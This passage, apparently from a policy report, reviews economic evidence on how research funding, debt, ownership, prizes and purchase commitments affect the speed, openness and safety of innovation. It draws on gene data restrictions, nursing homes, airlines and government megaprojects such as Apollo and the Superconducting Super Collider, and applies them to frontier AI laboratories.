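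Williams then followed the same genes over time. While Celera held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it each year, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes. The most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research interest did not predict which were released first. Through 2009, when the data end, scientists knew less about the 2003 genes, which had been restricted for an extra year. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research. Williams puts the overall reduction at 20–30%, though the separate estimates range from about 12% to 45% of the relevant average.

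Scientists may have switched to other genes, in which case the total loss to research was smaller. Williams also takes Celera's existence as given. If the prospect of selling data sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, the earlier start could have been worth more than the lost research. Williams suggests that the government or someone else could have paid Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain.

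In theory, Celera and its customers should have been able to agree on licences that suited both, but Williams thinks several things got in the way. Celera did not know what it would cost another company to develop a test. A company that asked for a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which might copy it. Some academics were unsure whether they could share the data with their own students.

Other studies disagree on how general the result is. Williams cites work by Fiona Murray and colleagues, who found that after the chemical company DuPont's restrictions on certain genetically engineered mice ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20–40% relative to papers on other mice. But *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect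 on later research or commercial investment. The results probably differ because patents are published for anyone to read, whereas Celera's customers needed a contract before they could use the data commercially. None of these studies tests whether daily release was better than monthly or quarterly release.

### Patience, grants and stock market listings

In the model of a laboratory with a loan falling due, the repayment date made the owners hurry, and scientists on short grants face similar pressure when their funder reviews them. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that tolerates early failure and judges people on long-term results, with scientists on NIH grants, which had short review cycles and deliverables set in advance. They took 73 biologists appointed by the institute in 1993–95,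 matched them statistically with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records, and followed them until 2006. The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison implied they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They were also more likely to move into new subjects.

The institute may have chosen scientists whose promise did not yet show in their publication records. It also gave them generous funds and prestige as well as time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the extra time. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to do so in a 2023 working paper by asking academics how they would use hypothetical grants of random size and length. Both longer and larger grants made them care less about speed, but the effects were small, and most would give up very little money for more time.

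Companies also seem to avoid research that pays off slowly. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) studied this in cancer trials. A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show fairly quickly whether a drug prolongs life, while a prevention trial may take well over a decade. Companies usually file for a patent before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves them fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Budish and colleagues found that companies ran fewer trials where survival took longer to measure, and that this pattern was weaker for publicly funded trials. They estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life as a result. Early and advanced cancers differ in other ways too, but companies invested more in blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs that a treatment works. This suggests that the delay itself discourages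 investment.

A public grant can also lead to private equity. The US Department of Energy ranks small firms that apply for research grants and funds those above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the grant. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared these firms and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, which is equity for young companies. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported an increase from 10% to 19%. Winners also had more patents and revenue, and the effect was stronger for firms short of cash.

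The award could have attracted investors by acting as a seal of approval, but Howell thought this unlikely. Santoleri et al. later confirmed this view in a European study with the same design, in which some firms received an official mark of quality but no money and did no better for it. The second-phase grants Howell studied were much larger, but in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of the research, Howell reports no measurable effect from them beyond a small rise in well-cited patents. Almost 40% of first-phase winners did not apply for a second-phase grant.

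Howell's method measures the effect of grants only on firms near the cutoff, and some other studies have not found that grants add to private spending. In an earlier study of the same federal programme, Scott Wallsten concluded in 2000 that firms cut their own research budgets by a dollar for each dollar of grant. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members of the American chip consortium SEMATECH also spent less on research than they otherwise would have.

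Shai Bernstein (2015) studied how listing on a stock market affects a company's research. Firms that list differ from firms that don't, so Bernstein compared about 1,500 firms that completed a listing with about 300 that filed for one and then withdrew. Firms often withdraw because the stock market falls just after they file, which has little to do with the quality of their research. The firms that listed produced about as many patents as the others, but their patents drew roughly 40% fewer citations. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed firms made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies.

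Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu (2017) found a more favourable result for listing in industries that depend on outside money, where listed companies spent more on research than similar private ones and had better patents. In industries that could fund themselves, listed companies had no such advantage. A frontier AI laboratory depends heavily on outside money, so their result may fit it better than Bernstein's average. Bernstein's finding about departing inventors still seems relevant to a company like Anthropic, because a listing lets employees sell their shares and spend the money elsewhere.

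These studies count papers, patents and trials. None of them records how long a finished product waited before release.

### Debt, profits and the care of workers, passengers and patients

Jensen and Meckling's risk-shifting model implies that indebted owners will take chances at other people's expense, and Myers's model implies that they will neglect worthwhile repairs. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) looked for such behavior in injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from individual worksites. Injury rates were higher at firms with more debt, rose when a firm's cash flow suddenly fell, and dropped when it suddenly improved. The cash flow results strengthen the study, because firms may borrow heavily for reasons that also make their workplaces dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's market value fell as its injury rate rose, which suggests that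 firms short of cash cut back on safety measures that would have paid for themselves.

Injuries can fall even when a company takes on more debt, if a change of owner outweighs the pressure of that debt. In 2021 Cohn and Wardlaw, with Nicole Nestoriak, studied private equity buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. Injury rates fell after buyouts of publicly traded companies, and stayed lower. The new owners may have managed the sites better, or the old managers may have skimped on safety to meet quarterly profit targets.

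Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents, especially the smaller airlines. Rose could control for differences between airlines that stayed the same over time, but bad management could still cause both financial losses and accidents. Accidents are also so rare that a few can change the estimates. An earlier study of airlines by Devra Golbe (1986) found no reliable link between profits and safety. All the airlines Rose studied had to meet the same federal safety rules, which limited how much a struggling airline could save on maintenance and training.

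Nursing homes allow a comparison between owners who may keep a profit and managers who may not. Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies published since 1965. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. The rest found mixed differences or none. In the pooled figures, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer official citations for poor care, but those differences could have been due to chance.

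Patients and their families choose a nursing home, so healthier people may end up in nonprofit ones. David Grabowski and colleagues (2013) dealt with this by using the distance from a patient's house to the nearest nonprofit home, which affects the choice of home but should not affect health. Patients who went to nonprofit homes after a hospital stay returned to hospital less often and regained more mobility. Atul Gupta and colleagues, including Howell, later found that when private equity firms bought nursing homes, deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth. This is the opposite of what Cohn and colleagues saw in factories. Nursing home patients find it hard to judge their care and the government pays much of the bill, so an owner can cut staff without losing much income.

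Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes when customers cannot judge quality. The homes mostly had the same customers and the same public payers, so these studies compare organisations by who controls them and may keep their surplus, not by where their money comes from. A nonprofit AI laboratory funded by subscriptions would be more like the nonprofit homes than one funded by gifts would be.

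### How far the results apply to AI laboratories

Williams had data on thousands of genes, but most of these methods cannot work with a handful of laboratories. Suppose someone compared five laboratories that depend on equity with five that do not, and that the time each spent testing a finished model had a standard deviation of half the average for reasons unrelated to money. A real difference of 25% between the groups would be smaller than the comparison's standard error of about 32%. Detecting it reliably would take about 63 laboratories in each group.

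The early-stage energy grants were about $150,000 each, while one of the largest AI training runs costs roughly a billion dollars. Evidence from grants that let start-ups build a first prototype is therefore of little help in judging whether a government could fund a frontier laboratory year after year. It does suggest that a small public grant may attract shareholders instead of replacing them.

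Restrictions like Celera's would probably have an effect in the same direction in AI, but not of the same size. A researcher who can use a model only through a company's paid service faces some of the same obstacles, including contract terms and the risk of revealing an idea to a possible competitor. But a gene sequence from 2001 is still useful decades later, whereas a model loses much of its value once better ones appear, so a two-year delay could set outside researchers back more. Releasing a gene sequence also carried much less risk than releasing the weights of a model that can help criminals, and Williams's estimates count only the benefits of openness.

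The injury and accident studies are most relevant to laboratories that are short of money. Anthropic has large reserves of cash and credit, but a smaller laboratory that has borrowed to buy chips might be short of money, as might a charity whose main donor has lost interest. The danger could be greater there than in a factory or an airline, because regulators count injuries and crashes, while a laboratory that shortens its tests may leave no public record of it.

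The genome race is the closest structural match to frontier AI development, because a few well-funded teams with different owners used similar machines to pursue the same result. But it is only one case, and its fixed endpoint makes it unusual. Once the public project had posted the complete sequence, Celera had no sequence left to sell. A government that released a frontier AI model would still face companies training the next one.

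## Prizes and purchase commitments: contest records and experiments

If a government had paid Celera a lump sum to put its gene sequences in the public domain, as Williams suggested, it would have rewarded work already done. More often, sponsors name the goal and the reward in advance, either by offering a single prize or by making an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it.

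### When a prize beats a grant or a patent

The choice between prizes, patents, and research contracts or grants depends largely on what the sponsor knows. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts on this basis, and Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal treatment of the question. To give a grant, a sponsor has to judge who can do the work and roughly what it will cost. Patents require neither judgement, because companies choose projects with their own money, but customers then pay monopoly prices. A prize sponsor must know what the result is worth and recognise it on delivery, but can leave the contestants to work out who can produce it and at what cost.

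Suppose a ministry values a model that passes a certain test at $3 billion. One laboratory could build it for $1 billion and another for $4 billion, but the ministry cannot tell which is which. If it gives a $1 billion grant to the wrong one, the money will run out before the model is finished. If it offers a $2 billion prize instead, the higher-cost laboratory stays out and the lower-cost one builds the model. The ministry pays $1 billion more than it would have if it had known each laboratory's costs, but it gets the model without having to identify the lower-cost laboratory.

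Prizes don't always select the contestant with the lowest cost. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, imagine a $100 prize and two firms that could win it at costs of $70 and $60. If both enter, each expects to win $50, which is less than its cost, so only one will enter. It may be the higher-cost firm if that firm moves first.

The sponsor also has to define success in terms a court could check, and contestants have to believe the sponsor will pay. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the money. A prize for building "a very capable and safe AI model" would invite similar disputes.

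### What it costs to enter

If n equally able laboratories each spend c to compete for a prize and one is certain to win, each has a 1/n chance, so entering is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds n × c. With five laboratories and a frontier run costing $1 billion, the prize must exceed $5 billion. Together the five spend $5 billion to produce one winner, whereas a grant to any one of them would have cost $1 billion.

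The prize looks better when a run may fail. Suppose each run has an even chance of reaching the goal. At least one of the five then succeeds 97% of the time. The prize has to be about $5.2 billion, which costs the sponsor $5 billion on average because sometimes nobody wins. The sponsor could get the same 97% chance by giving up to five grants, one at a time, and stopping at the first success. That would cost about $1.9 billion on average but could take five times as long. Similarly, fewer than one in five drug company projects succeeds, so Maurer and Scotchmer reckon that the reward for a success must be at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

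Each entrant has to raise its $1 billion before anyone wins. A bank that relied on the prize for repayment would recover its money one time in five, so it would need the whole $5 billion in return for lending $1 billion, which would make the loan effectively equity. Entrants therefore still need shareholders, donors, or lenders who can claim the laboratories' other assets. An investor could remove the risk by backing all five laboratories, but would then make more by closing four and winning with the fifth.

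A smaller prize is enough if contestants gain from the attempt. If each laboratory expects to earn back $800 million from customers whether or not it wins, its net cost of entry is only $200 million, and a prize of just over $1 billion will attract all five. Customers then pay for most of the work. For risky research, Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2012), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, favour having buyers cover more of the cost in advance or commit to pay.

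### A century of farm machinery

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found only one study that established an effect of prizes announced in advance on the amount of innovation. That study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), examines the contests for new farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows. Engineers tested the machines, often on working farms, and withheld a prize if no machine was good enough. The study matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 with British patents.

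If a society offers prizes in fields that are already advancing quickly, the prizes will seem to have caused the advance. Brunt and colleagues therefore rely most on the years 1856–72, when the society rotated its prizes between three groups of machines on a schedule fixed in advance. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the same category and 18% more patents that their owners renewed. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents. Over the whole century, they found no statistically significant effect on patents, though prizes attracted more entrants.

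Money mattered little partly because the prizes were small. The average cash prize was about a third of the sale price of one machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that prizes "do not reimburse them for their expenses and loss of time". They entered because a medal helped them sell machines. AI companies already get similar publicity from public rankings of their models, so a medal would probably help them less.

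Inventors may also have switched to the prize categories from other work. The 2011 paper found no sign of this, but in the version published in 2012, Brunt and colleagues wrote that redirected effort explained part of the increase. They also could not rule out that some inventors held back patents until a suitable show.

### How many contestants to admit

By the entry condition, each additional contestant makes the others less willing to spend, but also adds another chance of finding a good solution. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete in separate virtual rooms to solve the same problems in 75 minutes. Their study was observational, but differences in room size were nearly random because some people signed up and never appeared.

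Across 9,661 room contests, almost all with 15 to 20 people, each extra rival lowered the average score by about 5 points from a mean of 283. The best score in the room fell by less than one point per extra rival, which could be chance. On problems that combined several fields and had no standard method, extra rivals raised the best score.

If frontier training mostly applies known methods with more computing, admitting a sixth laboratory would add a lot of cost and little chance of a better result. A sixth could be worth admitting for research into a new method. However, the programmers risked about an hour of their time, and nobody has tested how contestants respond when entry costs $1 billion.

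Rethink Priorities also describes true field experiments, all with small stakes. Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons ran a software contest with 184 participants and up to $15,000 in prizes. A single prize led to more novel entries than several smaller prizes did. But Hofstetter and colleagues found that people who won nothing in the first of a series of contests put less effort into the next. A sponsor who wants several laboratories to remain at the frontier should probably pay the runners-up as well.

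### Spaceflight and driverless cars

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to carry three people, or the equivalent weight, 100 kilometres up twice within two weeks. A team funded by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, won it in 2004. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams had spent more than $100 million between them, or nearly $4 million each on average, while average winnings were under $0.4 million. The contestants must have wanted something besides the prize money, such as fame or a start in space tourism.

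The US military research agency DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, with a $1 million prize. Fifteen vehicles attempted a 142-mile desert course and none finished. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005 over 132 miles. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge* account, five teams completed the course, and Stanford's team won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Rethink Priorities quotes an estimate that the entrants spent 50 times the prize money.

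Rethink Priorities did not check these figures and warns that people write more about successful contests. It guesses that entrants in a large contest spend between two and ten times the purse. Such ratios benefit the sponsor, but someone else has to pay the difference. Universities, companies and a billionaire might put a few million dollars into an interesting project, but 26 teams are much less likely to find $1 billion each for a prize worth a tenth of what they spent.

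The race may have mattered more for the people it brought together. Sigurdson (2021), as summarised by Rethink Priorities, compared scientists who took part in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not. Over the next ten years, the participants worked with 31% more co-authors a year and published more often with people from other disciplines.

### Promising to buy vaccines

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers that agreed to supply poorer countries at no more than $3.50 a dose would receive a share of this money in addition to the sale price. The contract was binding because buyers might otherwise wait until the factories were running and then bargain the price down to the cost of making a dose.

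*Prizes vs Patents*, an online survey of this literature, summarises Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder's 2020 assessment of a vaccine purchase commitment. In 2010, the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, and the Serum Institute of India entered in 2019 at a lower price. The programme reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate about five years sooner than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

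Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what would have happened without the commitment. It was also a weak test of whether such promises can pay for research, since the vaccine already existed or was close to completion and the main task was to build factories. Rethink Priorities cites one estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is expensive compared with other vaccine programmes.

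A government could similarly promise to buy a fixed amount of use from any AI model that passes its tests. Unlike a prize, this would pay only for a model that people wanted to use. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) also favors this kind of reward in a theoretical model, where the sponsor relies mainly on a supply contract and adds cash as a supplement. But the laboratory would still have to pay for the training run first. GSK and Pfizer had income from other products, while a new laboratory would need a lender or shareholders willing to bet that its model would pass. The vaccine buyers received doses but not the means to make them, and a commitment to buy access to a model would likewise not make it open unless the contract required publication.

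### AI prizes

The best-known AI prizes are tiny beside the roughly $1 billion that a frontier run costs.

| Prize | Largest single award | Share of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize | $5 million | 0.5% |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023–25) | $4 million | 0.4% |
| ARC Prize (2025 contest) | $0.7 million | 0.07% |

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, set up the Mathematical Olympiad Prize in 2023 with $10 million. Half is for the first publicly shared model to perform at the level of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in a contest that the organisers approve. The rest goes to smaller contests, the third of which opened in November 2025 with about $2.2 million in prizes. The ARC Prize rewards programs that solve visual puzzles people find easy. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams competed for $29.5 million in prizes by building systems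 that find and repair weaknesses in software.

Contestants could afford to enter because others had already paid for the expensive step of training a model. The teams that won the first two Olympiad contests adapted models that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had trained and published, so the prizes paid for the adaptation but not the training.

The prizes also had little influence on the leading AI companies. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of ARC puzzles, above the 85% needed for that year's grand prize. It could not win because it used far more computing than the contest allowed and OpenAI did not publish the model. The $600,000 prize was too small to change either choice for a company spending billions of dollars a year on computing.

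### Speed, openness and safety

A prize for finishing first gives contestants a reason to hurry. In the economic models, one laboratory's finished model is worth $21 billion on average if it releases now and $22.8 billion if it tests first. Suppose a prize of P billion dollars goes to the first laboratory to release a model that reaches a certain score, and that testing cuts this laboratory's chance of being first from 50% to 20%. Releasing now is then worth 21 + 0.5 × P and testing first is worth 22.8 + 0.2 × P, so a prize above $6 billion would make it skip the tests. If the sponsor pays only after the model has run for a year without a serious failure, the threshold rises to about $11 billion.

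The contest to fly non-stop from New York to Paris, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, shows how much risk contestants may accept. Maurer and Scotchmer report that the teams together spent about $400,000 and that several aircraft crashed on take-off or disappeared. A sponsor can reduce the rush to finish first by fixing a date, as DARPA did, and paying for the best performance on that day. Teams then gain nothing by finishing early, though they still have to meet the deadline.

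Sponsors can secure openness more directly by making publication a condition of payment. France did this in 1810, when it required Nicolas Appert to publish his method of preserving food before he could collect his prize. The condition drives away contestants with something valuable to protect. *Prestige and Profit*, Zorina Khan's study of prizes at the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. In the 2024 ARC contest, a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code, so first place went to a team with 53.5%. The laboratory in the earlier example would lose $9 billion of its model's value by publishing the weights, so the prize would have to exceed that amount.

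A prize rewards safety only if its winning criterion measures safety. Sponsors sometimes enforce demanding criteria. In the 1990s, an American prize of $30 million for an efficient refrigerator required the winner to sell 250,000 of them by 1997. Whirlpool won the contest but sold only 200,000 and received nothing. A sponsor could similarly refuse to pay for a model that fails a set of safety tests, but laboratories would work on the dangers covered by the tests and have no extra reason to look for others.

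TopCoder dealt with a similar problem by rewarding contestants for finding faults in one another's work. After the programming ended, anyone could submit a case they thought would break a rival's program. If it did, they gained 50 points and the rival lost all the points for that problem; if it didn't, they lost 25 points. A sponsor could set aside part of an AI prize for rivals who find dangerous behaviour in the leading model before its release. Rivals would know where to look and have a strong reason to report what they found.

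## Case histories of government megaprojects: the atomic bomb, Apollo and the Superconducting Super Collider

When the United States government set out to build an atomic bomb in 1942, it funded several competing methods at once, before it knew which would work, whereas a prize sponsor leaves contestants to find their own money. The government later paid for the Apollo moon landings, and began and then abandoned the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Official histories, audits and accident inquiries describe how these projects handled money and safety in far more detail than outsiders have for any AI laboratory.

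### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project (1942–46) was the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, at first out of fear that Germany would build one sooner. The early estimates were far too low. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September 1942, recalled in a memoir quoted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025) that the Army expected to spend less than $100 million in total. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942–44 and a final cost of $2.2 billion. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output. US output is now above $30 trillion a year, so 0.4% would be more than $120 billion, about three times what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in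 a year at its third-quarter rate.

Much of the Manhattan Project's money paid for different routes to the same goal. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium enriched in a rare form of the element, and in 1942 nobody knew how to make enough of either. By the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the Army had spent $512 million on one uranium enrichment plant, $478 million on a second that worked differently, $16 million on a third, and $390 million on making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Engineers eventually ran uranium through the three enrichment plants in sequence because no single plant worked fast enough. A sponsor with more time could have tried the methods one after another and saved most of this money. The laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs accounted for only 4% of the project's total cost, according to Restricted Data,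 a blog on nuclear history.

Hardly anyone except the president could stop the atomic bomb project from outside. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt at the end of 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million. Restricted Data's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) quotes Bush's warning that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 their leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". But James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that the project would be relentlessly investigated if it failed, which gave its managers another reason to have a bomb ready before the war ended.

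The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945, 31 months after Roosevelt's final approval. Allied investigators had concluded in late 1944 that Germany, the original rival, was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly everyone else carried on, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Groves pushed to hold the test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and it took place the day before the conference opened.

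Groves's staff kept most workers ignorant of anything beyond their own jobs. The project still led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), and Soviet spies obtained the plutonium bomb's design. Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture "Los Alamos from Below" that workers at the enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. The Army let Feynman explain the danger only after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could.

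The project's managers took some dangers seriously. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, although the formal report came out only in 1946. The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford reactors miles apart and gave them about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary. The extra channels kept the project on schedule when an unforeseen reaction product shut down the first reactor. The Army gave less consideration to people living downwind of the first test. It had evacuation teams standing by but warned none of the residents. Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to find a site with no inhabitants within 150 miles before repeating the test. This fits the economic models, in which a developer guards against accidents that would harm its own interests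 and neglects harm to outsiders.

### Apollo and the fire of 1967

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a moon landing by the end of the decade. The cost estimate had already grown before Congress saw it, according to an account quoted in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal. NASA's engineers estimated about $7 billion, and their managers raised this to $10–12 billion. Within hours, the agency's head, James Webb, had changed it to $20 billion and sent it to the vice president. Webb's deputy, Robert Seamans, said "we were aghast".

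The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022) gives a final cost of $25.8 billion, including facilities and overhead, which is 29% more than Webb's figure and 3.7 times the engineers' figure. The Congressional Research Service uses a narrower total of $19.4 billion. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, at 2.2% of the federal budget and 0.4% of national output. Congress voted on the funding every year and could have ended the programme at any vote. It was cutting NASA's budget requests before the first landing, and in 1970 NASA cancelled three later landings.

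On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA had filled their capsule with pure oxygen above normal air pressure, and an electrical spark probably lit the materials inside. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the pressure of the fire held it shut. Although NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen, nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no rescue team was waiting.

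The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists bad wiring, leaking coolant and poor quality control. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the capsule without carrying out 113 significant engineering orders. NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure at 5:30 on the evening before the test. The late revision left the staff too little time to learn the procedure, but the board decided that it did not contribute to the accident. Investigators also found a wrench socket left in the capsule.

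The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) mostly blames overconfidence after years of safe tests with oxygen. Neither the senators nor the board named the deadline as the cause. But Webb told the committee that some of the changes to the capsule, such as removing combustible material, drew on knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire and "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule".

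NASA also knew that its contractor was in trouble. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, Apollo's director, led a review of the company because of its "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed, a phrase from the review quoted in American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. Although Apollo launched its rockets in front of television cameras, the senators overseeing it heard of the review only after the fire. Two of them, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, feared that without the deaths the problems might never have come to light.

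After the fire, NASA set up a flight safety office independent of the flight programme, restricted combustible materials and ordered a quick-opening hatch. The first crewed flight slipped 20 months, to October 1968, and by May 1967 the estimated cost of the programme had risen by $472 million, or about 2%. Apollo still met Kennedy's deadline. Because NASA could make these changes on schedule and for a small increase in cost, its failure to make them before the fire is harder to excuse.

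### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber seals, called O-rings, did not close the gap. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold.

NASA set itself a demanding timetable for the shuttle, even though no moon race was under way and taxpayers covered most of the costs. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a plan for 24 flights a year by 1990, although NASA had struggled to fly nine in 1985. To stay within budget, NASA had cut $83 million from the $285 million that its managers needed for spares and other supplies, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready.

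The staff who might have objected had little power. One headquarters engineer spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. According to the Rogers Commission, O-rings in these joints showed damage or leaks on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next sixteen, but nobody analysed the trend. NASA kept flying while it worked on a 27-month repair programme.

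The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA pressed it to launch Challenger that day. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) covers the preceding years and concludes that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee admitted that Congress and the White House had added to the pressure by expecting reliable flights at internationally competitive prices.

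NASA was also selling launches to satellite companies at the time, and the committee blamed the attempt to turn a research agency into something like a business. This makes Challenger an unclear test of tax funding. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a better test, because the government had stopped using the shuttle for commercial satellites after 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board again found schedule pressure. Managers were working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for a stage of the International Space Station, which NASA needed to meet to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. Columbia seems to be a case of an agency hurrying to please the people who vote on its budget, as the economic models predict.

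### The Superconducting Super Collider

The collider was to be an 87-kilometre underground ring of magnets south of Dallas, where physicists would collide protons to search for new particles. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), tracked its rising cost.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
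| Mid-1993 | Over $11 billion | About 2003 |

Rezendes (1993) explained the last cost increase to a House subcommittee in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. The Department of Energy had left $1.2 billion out of its 1991 estimate, including $543 million for the detectors, the instruments that would record the collisions. Spreading the work over three more years added at least $1.6 billion. The contractor, a group of research universities with no systems for managing a project of this size, had identified up to $2 billion of further possible increases. More than 80% of the work remained.

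The Department of Energy was counting on other countries for $1.7 billion toward the collider. The GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) found that the department had secured about $15 million, mostly by valuing Russian and Chinese work at American prices and counting the difference as a gift. Only Japan could supply the billion dollars or more that the plan required. Japanese officials wanted firm support from Congress first, while Congress was waiting for foreign money. Riordan (2016), a historian of physics, points out that President Reagan's administration had launched the collider to restore American leadership in the field, which left other countries as junior partners.

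In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to proceed with construction of the Superconducting Super Collider. In October 1993, after spending about $2 billion, Congress cancelled the project and used that year's money to close it down. Finishing the collider would have cost at least another $9 billion, and most members of the House evidently thought the physics was worth less than that. Congress could have afforded it, since the $640 million that the president requested for 1994 was under 0.05% of federal spending, about a fiftieth of Apollo's share at its peak. The cancellation went against the logic of the soft budget constraint, by which Congress should have kept paying. It also went against GAO's 1992 testimony *Federal Research*, which predicted that support would become more secure as spending mounted.

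### Voting on the money every year

Congress pays for most research through annual appropriations, laws that let an agency spend a set sum in a single year. A cut delays the work, and delay raises the total cost. Suppose a project needs $3 billion of construction, and keeping its staff and site costs $0.4 billion a year. A budget of $1 billion a year leaves $0.6 billion for construction, so the project takes five years and costs $5 billion. With $0.7 billion a year it takes ten years and costs $7 billion. With $0.4 billion a year it is never finished, because nothing is left for construction. The collider's managers likewise found that if they received no more than $650 million a year, they would need 18 more months and $570 million more in total, and that at $550 million a year they could not finish without changing how they built it.

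Shareholders do not pose this risk once they have paid, because an investor who loses confidence can sell the shares to someone else but the company keeps the cash. A laboratory that needs new investment every year is in a weaker position, but it can approach many investors, whereas the collider's managers depended mainly on one legislature.

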